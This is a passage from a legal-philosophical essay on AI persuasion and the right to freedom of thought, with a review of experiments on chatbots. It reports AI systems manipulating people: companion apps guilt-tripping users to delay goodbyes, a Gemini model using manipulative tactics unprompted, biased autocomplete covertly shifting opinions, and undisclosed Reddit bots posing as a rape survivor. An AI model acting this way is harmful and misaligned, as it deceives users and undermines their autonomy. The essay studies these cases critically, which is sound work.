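That description fits arguments and injections, but not everything in between. The smell of fresh bread may draw a shopper into a bakery without any reasoning, and a word may flash on a screen too briefly for her to notice. Both count as indirect because they reach her through her senses, yet she weighs neither. Since Ligthart and colleagues also count reading and looking at pictures as indirect, almost everything a persuader can do with words falls on the more acceptable side of the line. Shaheed reports the view that influence through "conscious and uncoerced processes" is legitimate at first sight but not in every case. Bublitz's distinction therefore explains why modification is presumptively wrong, but a court would need something more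 to decide when influence through words is wrong.

One candidate is whether the persuader gives reasons. *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, an article in moral philosophy, describes a right to form attitudes in the light of reasons. On this view, only influence that seeks to engage a person's rational faculties is fully permissible. The right protects people from forced brain surgery and subliminal messages, but also from any advertisement or nudge that offers no reasons. (A nudge steers people's choices by changing how someone presents the options.)

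This standard would go much too far as a reading of Article 18, though it is attractive as a moral ideal. A poster of a cold drink on a hot day gives nobody a reason to believe anything, so a town council that allowed one at a bus stop would be tolerating the violation of an absolute right. Moral philosophers who use the phrase "fully permissible" can still treat some influences as slightly wrong but acceptable overall, whereas a court applying Article 18 cannot, because the right is absolute.

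In 2014, Bublitz and the criminal law scholar Reinhard Merkel proposed a narrower right. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) describes it as protecting mental self-determination against manipulation and "severe" interference by the state or anyone else. Under a severity requirement, the drinks poster would not count as a violation, but a court would have to decide what makes an influence severe.

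### Shaheed's four factors

Shaheed suggests deciding case by case whether an influence amounts to manipulation, and lists four factors that a decision-maker could consider among others.

- **Consent.** Did the person agree to the influence, expressly or tacitly? Did they have the capacity to agree, and was their consent free and informed? Someone who buys a ticket to a hypnotist's show has consented to a good deal of influence that would be alarming on a train.
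- **Concealment.** Would a "reasonable person" have known about the intended influence? Shaheed's examples are whether an advertisement or government campaign carries a clear label, and whether a platform tells users when and why it removed or displayed something.
- **Unequal power.** Does the influencer have more power than the target, and use it to promote one narrative and exclude others? If so, is the practice limited, transparent and consistent, and can the target easily change it or appeal against it?
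- **Harm.** Did the influencer intend harm or cause it?

Under the "reasonable person" standard, a careless reader who overlooks a clear label has a weak complaint, but a victim of disguised advertising would not have to prove what she personally noticed. The questions about power seem designed for large institutions. A government or a social media platform can shut out other narratives, but a single persuader at home usually can't.

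The factors do not have fixed weights. Shaheed suggests giving priority to unequal power when software filters what children see, but requiring harm before criticising how parents influence their own children. Each approach is sensible, but varying the weights makes outcomes hard to predict. It also makes the judge's choice of weights very important, because O'Callaghan and colleagues observe that an absolute right should always prevail when it conflicts with another person's freedom of expression.

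### The dispute over harm

Commentators disagree about the fourth factor, harm. Some use it to separate manipulation from permissible influence. Others think harm makes a violation worse, but that a claimant doesn't have to prove harm to establish one.

Requiring harm would keep trivial cases out of human rights courts. A father who gets his daughter to eat by pretending that the spoon is an aeroplane hides his purpose from someone with far less power, but he does her no harm. However, a harm requirement would also excuse people who manipulate others for good ends. A health ministry could secretly pay popular novelists to make smokers in their books seem stupid, and defend the scheme by pointing to the lives it saved. An absolute right is supposed to rule out that defence. Shaheed notes that influence which undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought even if it achieves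 something most people consider good. That position fits the text of Article 18 better, though courts would then need another way to exclude cases like the father's.

A separate question is whether influence has to succeed to violate the right. In *How to think about freedom of thought (and opinion)*, Teo (2024) argues that manipulation should be defined objectively, regardless of its subjective effects on individuals, because otherwise the right would have little practical meaning in the age of AI. A good reason to agree is that causation is so hard to prove, as the families in the Judas Priest case found. And in *Kang*, an unsuccessful attempt at coercion was enough for a violation.

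However, a court that required neither harm nor effect would have to treat a clumsy trick that fooled nobody as a possible violation of an absolute right. It could avoid this by asking how the influence was designed, for instance whether it was likely to work on its targets. Keese and Leiser propose a different limit, which depends mainly on what the influence reaches in the target's mind.

### Keese and Leiser's threshold

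*Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference with the Right to Freedom* (Keese and Leiser, 2025), a chapter in O'Callaghan and Shiner's handbook, argues that freedom of thought protects mental autonomy and that covert online influence undermines it. Under its test, such influence interferes with the right only if it affects a person's mental autonomy "in a sufficiently global manner", so not all manipulation is a violation.

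Their first element is concealment, which is met if either the influence or its originator was hidden. It would be met if a reader could see that an article was meant to change her mind, but not that a mining company had paid for it. It would also be met if a viewer knew who made an advertisement but couldn't detect the technique it used.

The next element is met if the target belongs to a vulnerable category of people, or if there was an asymmetry of information or power. The second alternative is very broad. A mechanic knows more about cars than his customers do, and the operator of a large website knows more about its visitors than they know about the operator. This element will therefore exclude few cases online, so whether persuasion there counts as a violation will depend mostly on the other elements.

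Keese and Leiser then consider the importance of what the influence targeted. The influence satisfies this element if it targeted either a thought that meets the European Court of Human Rights' threshold for beliefs or mental processes linked with "core aspects of external autonomy". The latter presumably means the thinking behind major decisions about how to live, such as whether to marry, move house or change jobs. Including these processes makes the test much more useful, since few everyday opinions would meet the Court's threshold, and brings it closer to Rinaldi's proposal to protect the process of forming a judgment.

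Finally, they consider how often the influence occurred and how long it lasted. This helps to explain the word "global". Philosophers sometimes distinguish local autonomy, which concerns a single choice, from global autonomy, which concerns how a person runs her life. One misleading advertisement may distort a person's choice of toothpaste without affecting the rest of her thinking, but months of hidden influence by someone she relies on could affect how she forms opinions in general.

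Courts should be careful not to make duration a strict requirement. *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) uses Shakespeare's *Othello* as a paradigm of manipulation. Iago arranges for Othello to find a handkerchief, which Othello takes as proof that his wife has been unfaithful. Planting it takes Iago only a moment, but it destroys Othello's marriage. Frequency and duration are better understood as evidence of how far an influence reached, so a brief deception with enormous consequences could still count as a violation.

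The main strength of this test is that it excludes trivial matters from an absolute right without requiring harm. The father with the spoon hides his purpose from a vulnerable target, but he doesn't violate the right because he affects neither a serious belief nor a major decision. The drawback is that the right doesn't stop a persuader from exploiting anyone's weaknesses if the subject is trivial enough.

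### Three definitions of manipulation

Both tests rely on an idea of manipulation, which philosophers have defined in several ways. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her decision. The weaknesses include biases that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, and fears or hopes peculiar to one person. A manipulator can lie, but can also play on someone's guilt or desire without saying anything false.

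They emphasise concealment because people can allow for an influence they know about. A shopper who reaches for the sweets by the till can take the supermarket's influence into account only if she realises that it put them there to tempt her.

The best counterexample to the idea that manipulation must be hidden comes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, and Klenk uses it in *(Online) Manipulation*. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he makes no secret of why. After a stressful event she gives in, her work suffers and Adams gets the job. Adams seems to have manipulated her without hiding anything.

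Susser and colleagues suspect that apparent cases of open manipulation are usually failed attempts at hidden manipulation. This does not fit Adams, who succeeded without ever trying to hide anything. Knowing about a temptation doesn't always help a person resist it, especially if she is recovering from an addiction.

Klenk nevertheless explains why philosophers find the hidden-influence view tempting. If a manipulator works in the open and the target goes along willingly, it is hard to say what the manipulator did wrong. If the target goes along unwillingly, the case looks like coercion. Requiring concealment distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion, and philosophers who drop that requirement need another way to distinguish them.

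Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to give someone a faulty mental state. He compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. People should believe what the evidence supports, want what they have reason to want, and feel what suits the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from what the manipulator believes is its ideal setting. Iago, for example, wants Othello to feel a jealousy that Iago knows is groundless. The definition also covers Adams, who wants Wilson to give in to a craving that he knows she has every reason to resist.

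Anne Barnhill's example of a guilt trip is a problem for this definition. Mike thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels her holiday. Noggle's definition depends on the manipulator's own standards, and Mike sincerely believes that Janice ought to feel guilty. He therefore isn't manipulating her in Noggle's sense, though most people would say he is. Noggle could use an objective standard instead, but then anyone who honestly argued for a false conclusion would be a manipulator, including most scientists at some point in their careers.

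Klenk prefers to define manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants a particular reaction and doesn't care whether his method shows the target any reason for it. This definition covers Adams, who doesn't care whether Wilson has a good reason to drink. It also separates manipulation from coercion, because a robber needs his victim to see the reason for handing over her purse.

A lot of harmless behaviour is also careless in this sense. A man who puts on a silly voice to cheer up a friend doesn't care whether the voice gives her a reason to feel better, but few people would call that manipulation. The definition may also fail to cover Mike, if he believes he is showing Janice a genuine reason to stay at home.

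Each of these definitions would need an additional threshold to serve as a legal test, because manipulation is not always wrong. Susser and colleagues consider it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting healthier food at eye level, but add that the benefit may justify this. Jongepier and Klenk also allow that some manipulation may be unproblematic or even desirable. Philosophers can call an act manipulative and still ask whether it is justified. Interference with an absolute right can never be justified, so a court that treated all manipulation as a violation would have to rule against the cafeteria, whatever the benefit.

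Concealment is the easiest of the three ideas for a court to apply. Judges can establish what the target was told, whereas carelessness and Noggle's faulty states both depend on what the persuader believed or cared about. But Adams and the officers in *Larissis*, whose rank openly put pressure on their subordinates, are reasons not to require concealment. Shaheed's list can cover such cases because concealment is only one of its factors. Keese and Leiser's test can cover them only if a court is willing to find an interference when the first element is missing.

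### A salesman and a widow

A salesman of burglar alarms reads in the local paper that a man has died, and visits the widow three weeks after the funeral. He doesn't mention her husband. He says the street must be quiet at night, and asks who would hear her if something happened. After forty minutes she decides that she isn't safe in the house and buys an alarm at the normal price. Everything he told her was true, and she knew from the start that he was selling alarms. This section leaves aside for now whether human rights law binds a private salesman.

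Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the salesman manipulated the widow because he secretly exploited her grief. Shaheed's factors give a mixed result. She agreed to hear about alarms but did not know that he had chosen her because of her bereavement, so her consent was not fully informed. Concealment is less clear, because any reasonable person would know that he wanted to sell her something, though not why he came that week. He knew more and was more composed than she was, but she could have told him to leave. Harm is doubtful, because she paid a fair price for a product that works. A judge who considered harm essential would probably find no violation, but one who considered it only an aggravating factor could find a violation based on consent and unequal power.

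The answer is clearer under Keese and Leiser's test. The salesman hid part of his method, which may satisfy the first element, and the widow was vulnerable and knew less than he did. But a belief that she needs a burglar alarm is not a serious and cohesive conviction, and buying one is hardly a core aspect of how she lives. He also spoke to her only once, for less than an hour. There is no interference because he did not affect her mental autonomy in a sufficiently global manner.

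The tests give different results because Shaheed's factors mostly concern how the salesman treated the buyer, while Keese and Leiser also consider how much of her thinking he influenced. Their answer is better for an absolute right, because a court applying Article 18 could not balance her interests against anyone else's. The salesman's conduct was shabby, but consumer law can deal with it by weighing the buyer's weakness against the interests of honest traders, and giving her a refund if necessary.

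Now suppose the same man works for a property developer. He introduces himself as an old friend of her husband, visits every week for six months, and gradually convinces her that she can't cope alone and that her children want her to move. She sells the house to the developer for well below its value. He has hidden his purpose and his employer, exploited her grief, and steered a decision about where and how she will live. Under Shaheed's factors, she has not given informed consent, and the case involves concealment, unequal power and harm. All four of Keese and Leiser's elements are also present.

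The tests can also diverge in the opposite direction. Suppose the widow knows she is sinking into isolation and asks her sister to steer her back towards her former church, without telling her when or how. For a year the sister arranges chance meetings with old friends from the congregation and leaves hymn books lying about. The influence is hidden and prolonged, it concerns the widow's religion, and she is vulnerable, so it appears to meet all four of Keese and Leiser's elements. Under Shaheed's factors, her consent would count strongly in the sister's favour. Consent is not one of Keese and Leiser's elements, but they could reply that hidden influence does not undermine a person's mental autonomy if she asked for it.

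## What does AI persuasion do to people's beliefs?

The tests for manipulation depend partly on whether people notice an influence, how far it moves them and how long the change lasts. Experiments can establish these facts, and researchers have tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people. Most of them agreed to talk to a chatbot for money, so the experiments are much better at measuring the effect of a persuasive conversation than how often such conversations happen.

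When Shaheed wrote his UN report in 2021, the evidence came from studies of search engines and advertising. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in 2015 that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. But they used a mock search engine, and several of their experiments asked Americans about an Australian election whose candidates they barely knew. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that matching Facebook adverts to people's personalities increased clicks by up to 40 per cent and purchases by up to 50 per cent. Critics replied that Facebook's own software had helped choose who saw each advert, so the groups may have differed from the start. Clicks on cosmetics adverts are also poor evidence of people's beliefs.

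### Chatbots that argue openly

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political chatbots. The researchers recruited 76,977 people in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

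A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 2.9 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model, which moved readers by 6.1 points. The researchers then varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person, to find out which of these affected how persuasive it was.

Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from psychology, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than using no strategy. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

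Post-training, the training developers add after a model has learned from its main body of text, also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that openly available models achieved without it, and it made a small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was only about 0.6 points for models that leading companies had already trained heavily.

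The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, the researchers rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those initially opposed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

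When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive, which suggests that the chatbots didn't persuade people by lying. Their false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. If so, a chatbot that says only true things, like the sugar-tax voter's, can be just as persuasive.

These results make it hard to sort influences by whether they pass through a person's reasoning. A reasoning person is supposed to respond to facts and evidence, but nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes, or about one every 25 seconds. The participants could assess the arguments in the sense that they understood them, which they couldn't do with a hidden "do it" on a record, but they had to take most of the facts on trust.

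Elections are a harder test, because people usually have firmer views about candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts.

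Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump one moved a little over two points towards him. In Canada and Poland the average shift was about ten points. The American effect was small, though larger than a typical campaign advert's. Americans probably moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates, but the experiments can't confirm that.

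Nature Asia (2025) reports that all of these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. So AI can persuade people who know it is trying to, and a law requiring campaign chatbots to identify themselves would leave much of their persuasive power intact. The chatbots also made more inaccurate claims when arguing for some candidates than for others. A referee's report in the article's *Peer Review File* identifies the pro-Trump chatbot as the less accurate one.

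### Does personal data help?

Much of the concern about AI persuasion, including the Spanish Ombudsman's, is about messages tailored to individuals. The evidence that tailoring makes them much more persuasive is weaker than is often assumed.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personal information makes a debater more persuasive. In the experiment, 900 Americans debated a topic such as school uniforms for ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) from 26% to 161%. Without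 the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than humans. The information did not detectably help human debaters.

Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 with personal data was significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it, but this was due to a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) puts the difference in the odds of persuasion at 49%, with a confidence interval from −3% to 128%, and withdraws the claim of significance. The data are therefore compatible with personalization having no effect and with it more than doubling the odds. The finding that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than human opponents still stands, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the data.

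Hackenburg and colleagues had a large enough sample to settle how much personalization increased persuasion in their setting. They gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained the models on nine other facts, such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

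On the other side, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological traits did influence them, in marketing, politics and health. Several differences between the studies help to explain the disagreement:

- **What the researchers compared.** Salvi's headline figure compares a tailored chatbot with untailored humans, so it mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the AI. Hackenburg's compares chatbots with chatbots.
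- **What they tailored to.** Personality may offer more to work with than age or employment status. It is also possible that tailoring helps most with a short advert, which has only one chance to catch someone's interest.
- **What they measured.** Matz and colleagues' outcomes included how persuasive people found a message and how much they would pay for a product. Someone can admire an appeal without changing their mind.
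- **How much room the persuader had.** Salvi's instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage. A chatbot that can't pile up facts may depend more on choosing the right one.

The 0.43 points should also be read with caution because they measure what prior data about a person adds to a conversation that is already adapting to her. Even without that data, a chatbot responds to what the person says, so Hackenburg's "non-personalized" conversations still count as personalized persuasion in the sense used here. The advantage of conversation over a fixed message, at around three points, may include the benefit of that adaptation, but it may also come simply from hearing more arguments.

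The sugar-tax voter may therefore have changed her mind for reasons other than the campaign's use of her father's diabetes. That use is still relevant to whether she consented and whether the campaign exploited a weakness, but a court should not assume that the personal details were the main reason she changed her mind.

### Influence people don't notice

The clearest evidence of unnoticed influence comes from writing assistants that suggest how to finish a sentence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one answer. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these participants were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote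 without one. They were also more likely to give the assistant's opinion as their own in a survey afterwards.

The same research group then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) presented the results as a preprint, and *Science Advances* published them in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing in schools and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or that their views had shifted.

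The researchers also found that the assistant had a stronger effect than simply showing people arguments for the same position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* attributes this to users in effect writing the biased view themselves, since people tend to come to believe what they have written. That can't fully explain the effect, because people who rejected the suggested text also shifted their views. Perhaps reading a suggestion is enough to bring its argument to mind while a writer is deciding what she thinks.

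Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Treating concealment as the mark of manipulation assumes that people can adjust for an influence once they know about it, and this finding undermines that assumption. A label on the assistant would satisfy Shaheed's "reasonable person" but apparently not reduce the effect.

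The assumption holds up better when the AI is openly arguing. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. People can discount what a distrusted opponent says, but it is harder to discount a suggestion that appears while they are writing a sentence. If this difference is real, disclosure protects people better from hidden sponsors than from hidden techniques.

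The best-known test of undisclosed AI persuasion outside a laboratory took place on Reddit. For several months up to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as people such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments, but the researchers didn't tell the users or moderators until the experiment was over.

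On this forum, users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. In a draft, the researchers reported that their AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments, and that comments written without personal data did almost as well as tailored ones. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, there was an outcry and the researchers decided not to publish. The figures also deserve caution because the human comments were not a randomly assigned control group, and because a delta shows that someone conceded a point in public, which may not mean a lasting change of mind.

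The ethics of the experiment are easier to judge than its results. The forum's members had asked for persuasion, so they had consented to argument from strangers, but not to arguments that relied on an invented account of rape.

### Manipulative tactics and emotional pressure

Few researchers have directly compared manipulation with ordinary argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, did so with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers gave the model a side to promote without telling participants. They instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency, and another to promote its side without deceiving anyone. A control group read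 one-sided information cards.

In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's, so a model with a hidden goal sometimes manipulated people without being told to. The first version's extra manipulation made little difference to how persuasive it was. Both versions changed more minds about policy than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. The first version did better on one measure for investments and on one for supplements.

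Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other groups and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the first may reflect reverse causation, since a chatbot might turn to guilt when someone is already resisting. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that manipulation is exceptionally persuasive, because honest advocacy changed about as many minds. If manipulation is wrong, it must therefore be mostly because of how it treats people.

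Companion apps use emotional pressure for a different purpose, to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

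Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit company designed for mental wellbeing, produced none, so whether a companion chatbot uses these tactics depends on its design. The audit involved no real users, so it shows how the apps respond to a short script, not how they respond to someone who has used them for two years.

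The researchers then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell sent 0.23 further messages on average and left within 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The plea "I exist solely for you" had a smaller effect, but quadrupled the number of messages compared with the polite farewell.

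Some people stayed out of curiosity, and others because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, people recognised the tactics as manipulative and thought worse of the app. This is good evidence that manipulation can work without being hidden, as it did when Adams tempted Wilson to drink. It is also relevant to whether a target is free to leave, which was a major factor in the court cases, although the tactics delayed these participants by only a minute or two.

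Delaying a goodbye is a change in behaviour, which can happen without a change in belief. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions about issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

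The chatbots that changed people's opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Giving people a lot of information was among the best ways to change their opinion of a petition, but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign it. The researchers compared only 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a modest link between changing opinions and collecting signatures. But they also found that the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause. When a chatbot gets these people to sign, it leads them to act on an opinion they already hold, and a right to freedom of *thought* is less relevant to that than to changing the opinion.

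### How long the effects last

Keese and Leiser's test gives weight to frequency and duration, so it matters whether a changed opinion lasts. In most of these experiments, researchers asked for people's views right after the conversation, when some may simply have been agreeing with what they had just heard. Researchers who asked again later found the following.

| Experiment | Subject | Time of follow-up | How much of the effect was left |
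|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (GPT-4o) | UK political issues | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues (US experiment) | Presidential candidates | One month | About a third |
| Velez and colleagues (preliminary test) | Social media | Three weeks | About 60% |
| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* | Hostility between parties | More than two weeks | The changes did not last |

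The last of these, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), used a chatbot that contradicted people's expectations of political partisans, and feelings about opponents may revert faster than opinions on a policy. Based on the other figures, a single conversation can affect people for weeks, but most of the effect usually wears off within a month.

Someone who controls a person's everyday assistant can try to persuade them over many conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally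 into the conversation. The experiment ran for eight weeks, up to the end of September 2026.

Hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary between people), or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. A different group later had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

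The effect was small partly because people seldom talk to an assistant about anything related to basic income. The researchers had picked the subject because it comes up easily, but after five weeks only a third of users had encountered the argument. They added economic news and suggested topics to the app, yet 40% of users still hadn't encountered it by the end. Even among people who heard the argument, the researchers estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, and users who heard it more often were no more persuaded. A typical hidden mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 words naming the policy in the open conversation.

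The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, whereas a user might have met the hidden argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the hidden argument in the last day, its effect was larger, at about 0.1 standard deviations for the whole group and 0.14 for those who received it. Both figures are still less than half the open conversation's 0.36.

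Some users sensed that the assistant was trying to influence them. Those with the altered assistant rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them, and they were less willing to recommend it. We can't tell from this average how many people noticed. Everyone also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which would have made some of them more wary.

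A preliminary test in the same project is closer to the sugar-tax voter's case. The researchers paid 2,922 users to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a hidden instruction does shift opinions when the conversation is about the subject it concerns. The voter spent all twenty minutes discussing the tax, so the weak result from eight weeks of passing remarks gives little reason to doubt that the assistant could have influenced her.

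Long-term chatbot use may affect people's beliefs more through the relationship it builds than through repeated arguments. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations for some people, a questionnaire profile for others, and neither for the rest. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalization did. The chatbot wasn't promoting anything, so the experiment does not show whether people who feel close to a chatbot are easier to persuade. But it suggests that a persuader could become a trusted adviser without profiling anyone.

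### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments tested whether AI persuasion makes people less able to reconsider their views, which seems to be the injury that talk of mental autonomy describes. Someone who has been argued into supporting a tax and can still be argued out of it has changed their mind without losing that ability. Researchers could test for this injury by persuading one group, leaving another alone, and then giving both a strong argument for the opposite view to see which responds better. The nearest evidence concerns learning. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites research in which AI writing assistants led people to take mental shortcuts and learn less from writing. Most of the persuasion effects faded within a month, which is mildly reassuring, but opinions can drift back without people reconsidering them.

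Most of the topics studied would also be excluded by the stricter legal tests. Participants changed their minds about policies, candidates, and imaginary investment funds and supplements, but nobody tried to talk them out of a religion or a marriage. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues list further gaps in their own work, including highly personalized or subliminal techniques aimed at vulnerable people, voice and video, and companionship and romance. Hidden influence would most plausibly reach a person's whole way of thinking in these settings, where the evidence is thinnest. Some of that evidence will stay thin, because researchers are not allowed to deliberately inflict serious harm to test whether it can happen. Companies that run companion apps hold years of real conversations, which could show much more than five days or eight weeks of conversations with paid participants.

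It is also hard to prove that a chatbot changed a particular person's mind. An experiment compares groups, so it can show that a chatbot moved people by ten points on average, but not which of them would otherwise have kept their old opinions. In the Moscow Jehovah's Witnesses case, the European Court seemed willing to consider group comparisons as evidence of influence. The sugar-tax voter's lawyers could produce stronger evidence by testing her chatbot on a few thousand volunteers, half of whom would talk to it about something else. If it converted one in five opponents of the tax, they would have shown that it works, but a judge would still have to decide whether it had changed her mind.

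## Which kinds of AI persuasion would meet the legal tests?

A claimant who proved that a chatbot changed her mind would still have to show that it did so in a way the right to freedom of thought forbids. Her chances depend heavily on the kind of persuasion, as five cases illustrate.

- A campaign chatbot carries a label that names its sponsor and says it is there to persuade. It argues for a new bypass in a single ten-minute conversation, using accurate facts.
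- Undisclosed AI accounts pose as ordinary people on a discussion forum. They guess each poster's age, sex and politics from old posts and adapt their arguments accordingly.
- A writing assistant in an email program suggests sentences that favour one side of the debate on rent control. Its supplier doesn't tell users.
- A companion chatbot tells a lonely fifteen-year-old that it will be hurt if he logs off. He talks to it for hours every night for seven months.
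- A government makes one AI model the country's main source of information, in schools, offices and on phones, and instructs it to promote official doctrine.

The table applies Shaheed's four factors and the four elements of Keese and Leiser's test. The two sets overlap on concealment and unequal power. The table also includes whether the target could easily leave, because this best explains the court rulings. "Yes" means a factor points towards a violation. The results assume that the right binds all five persuaders.

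| Factor | Campaign chatbot | Undisclosed accounts | Writing assistant | Companion chatbot | State model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No informed consent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concealment | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Unequal power or a vulnerable target | Slightly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| Serious belief or major decision | No | Rarely | No | Probably | Yes |
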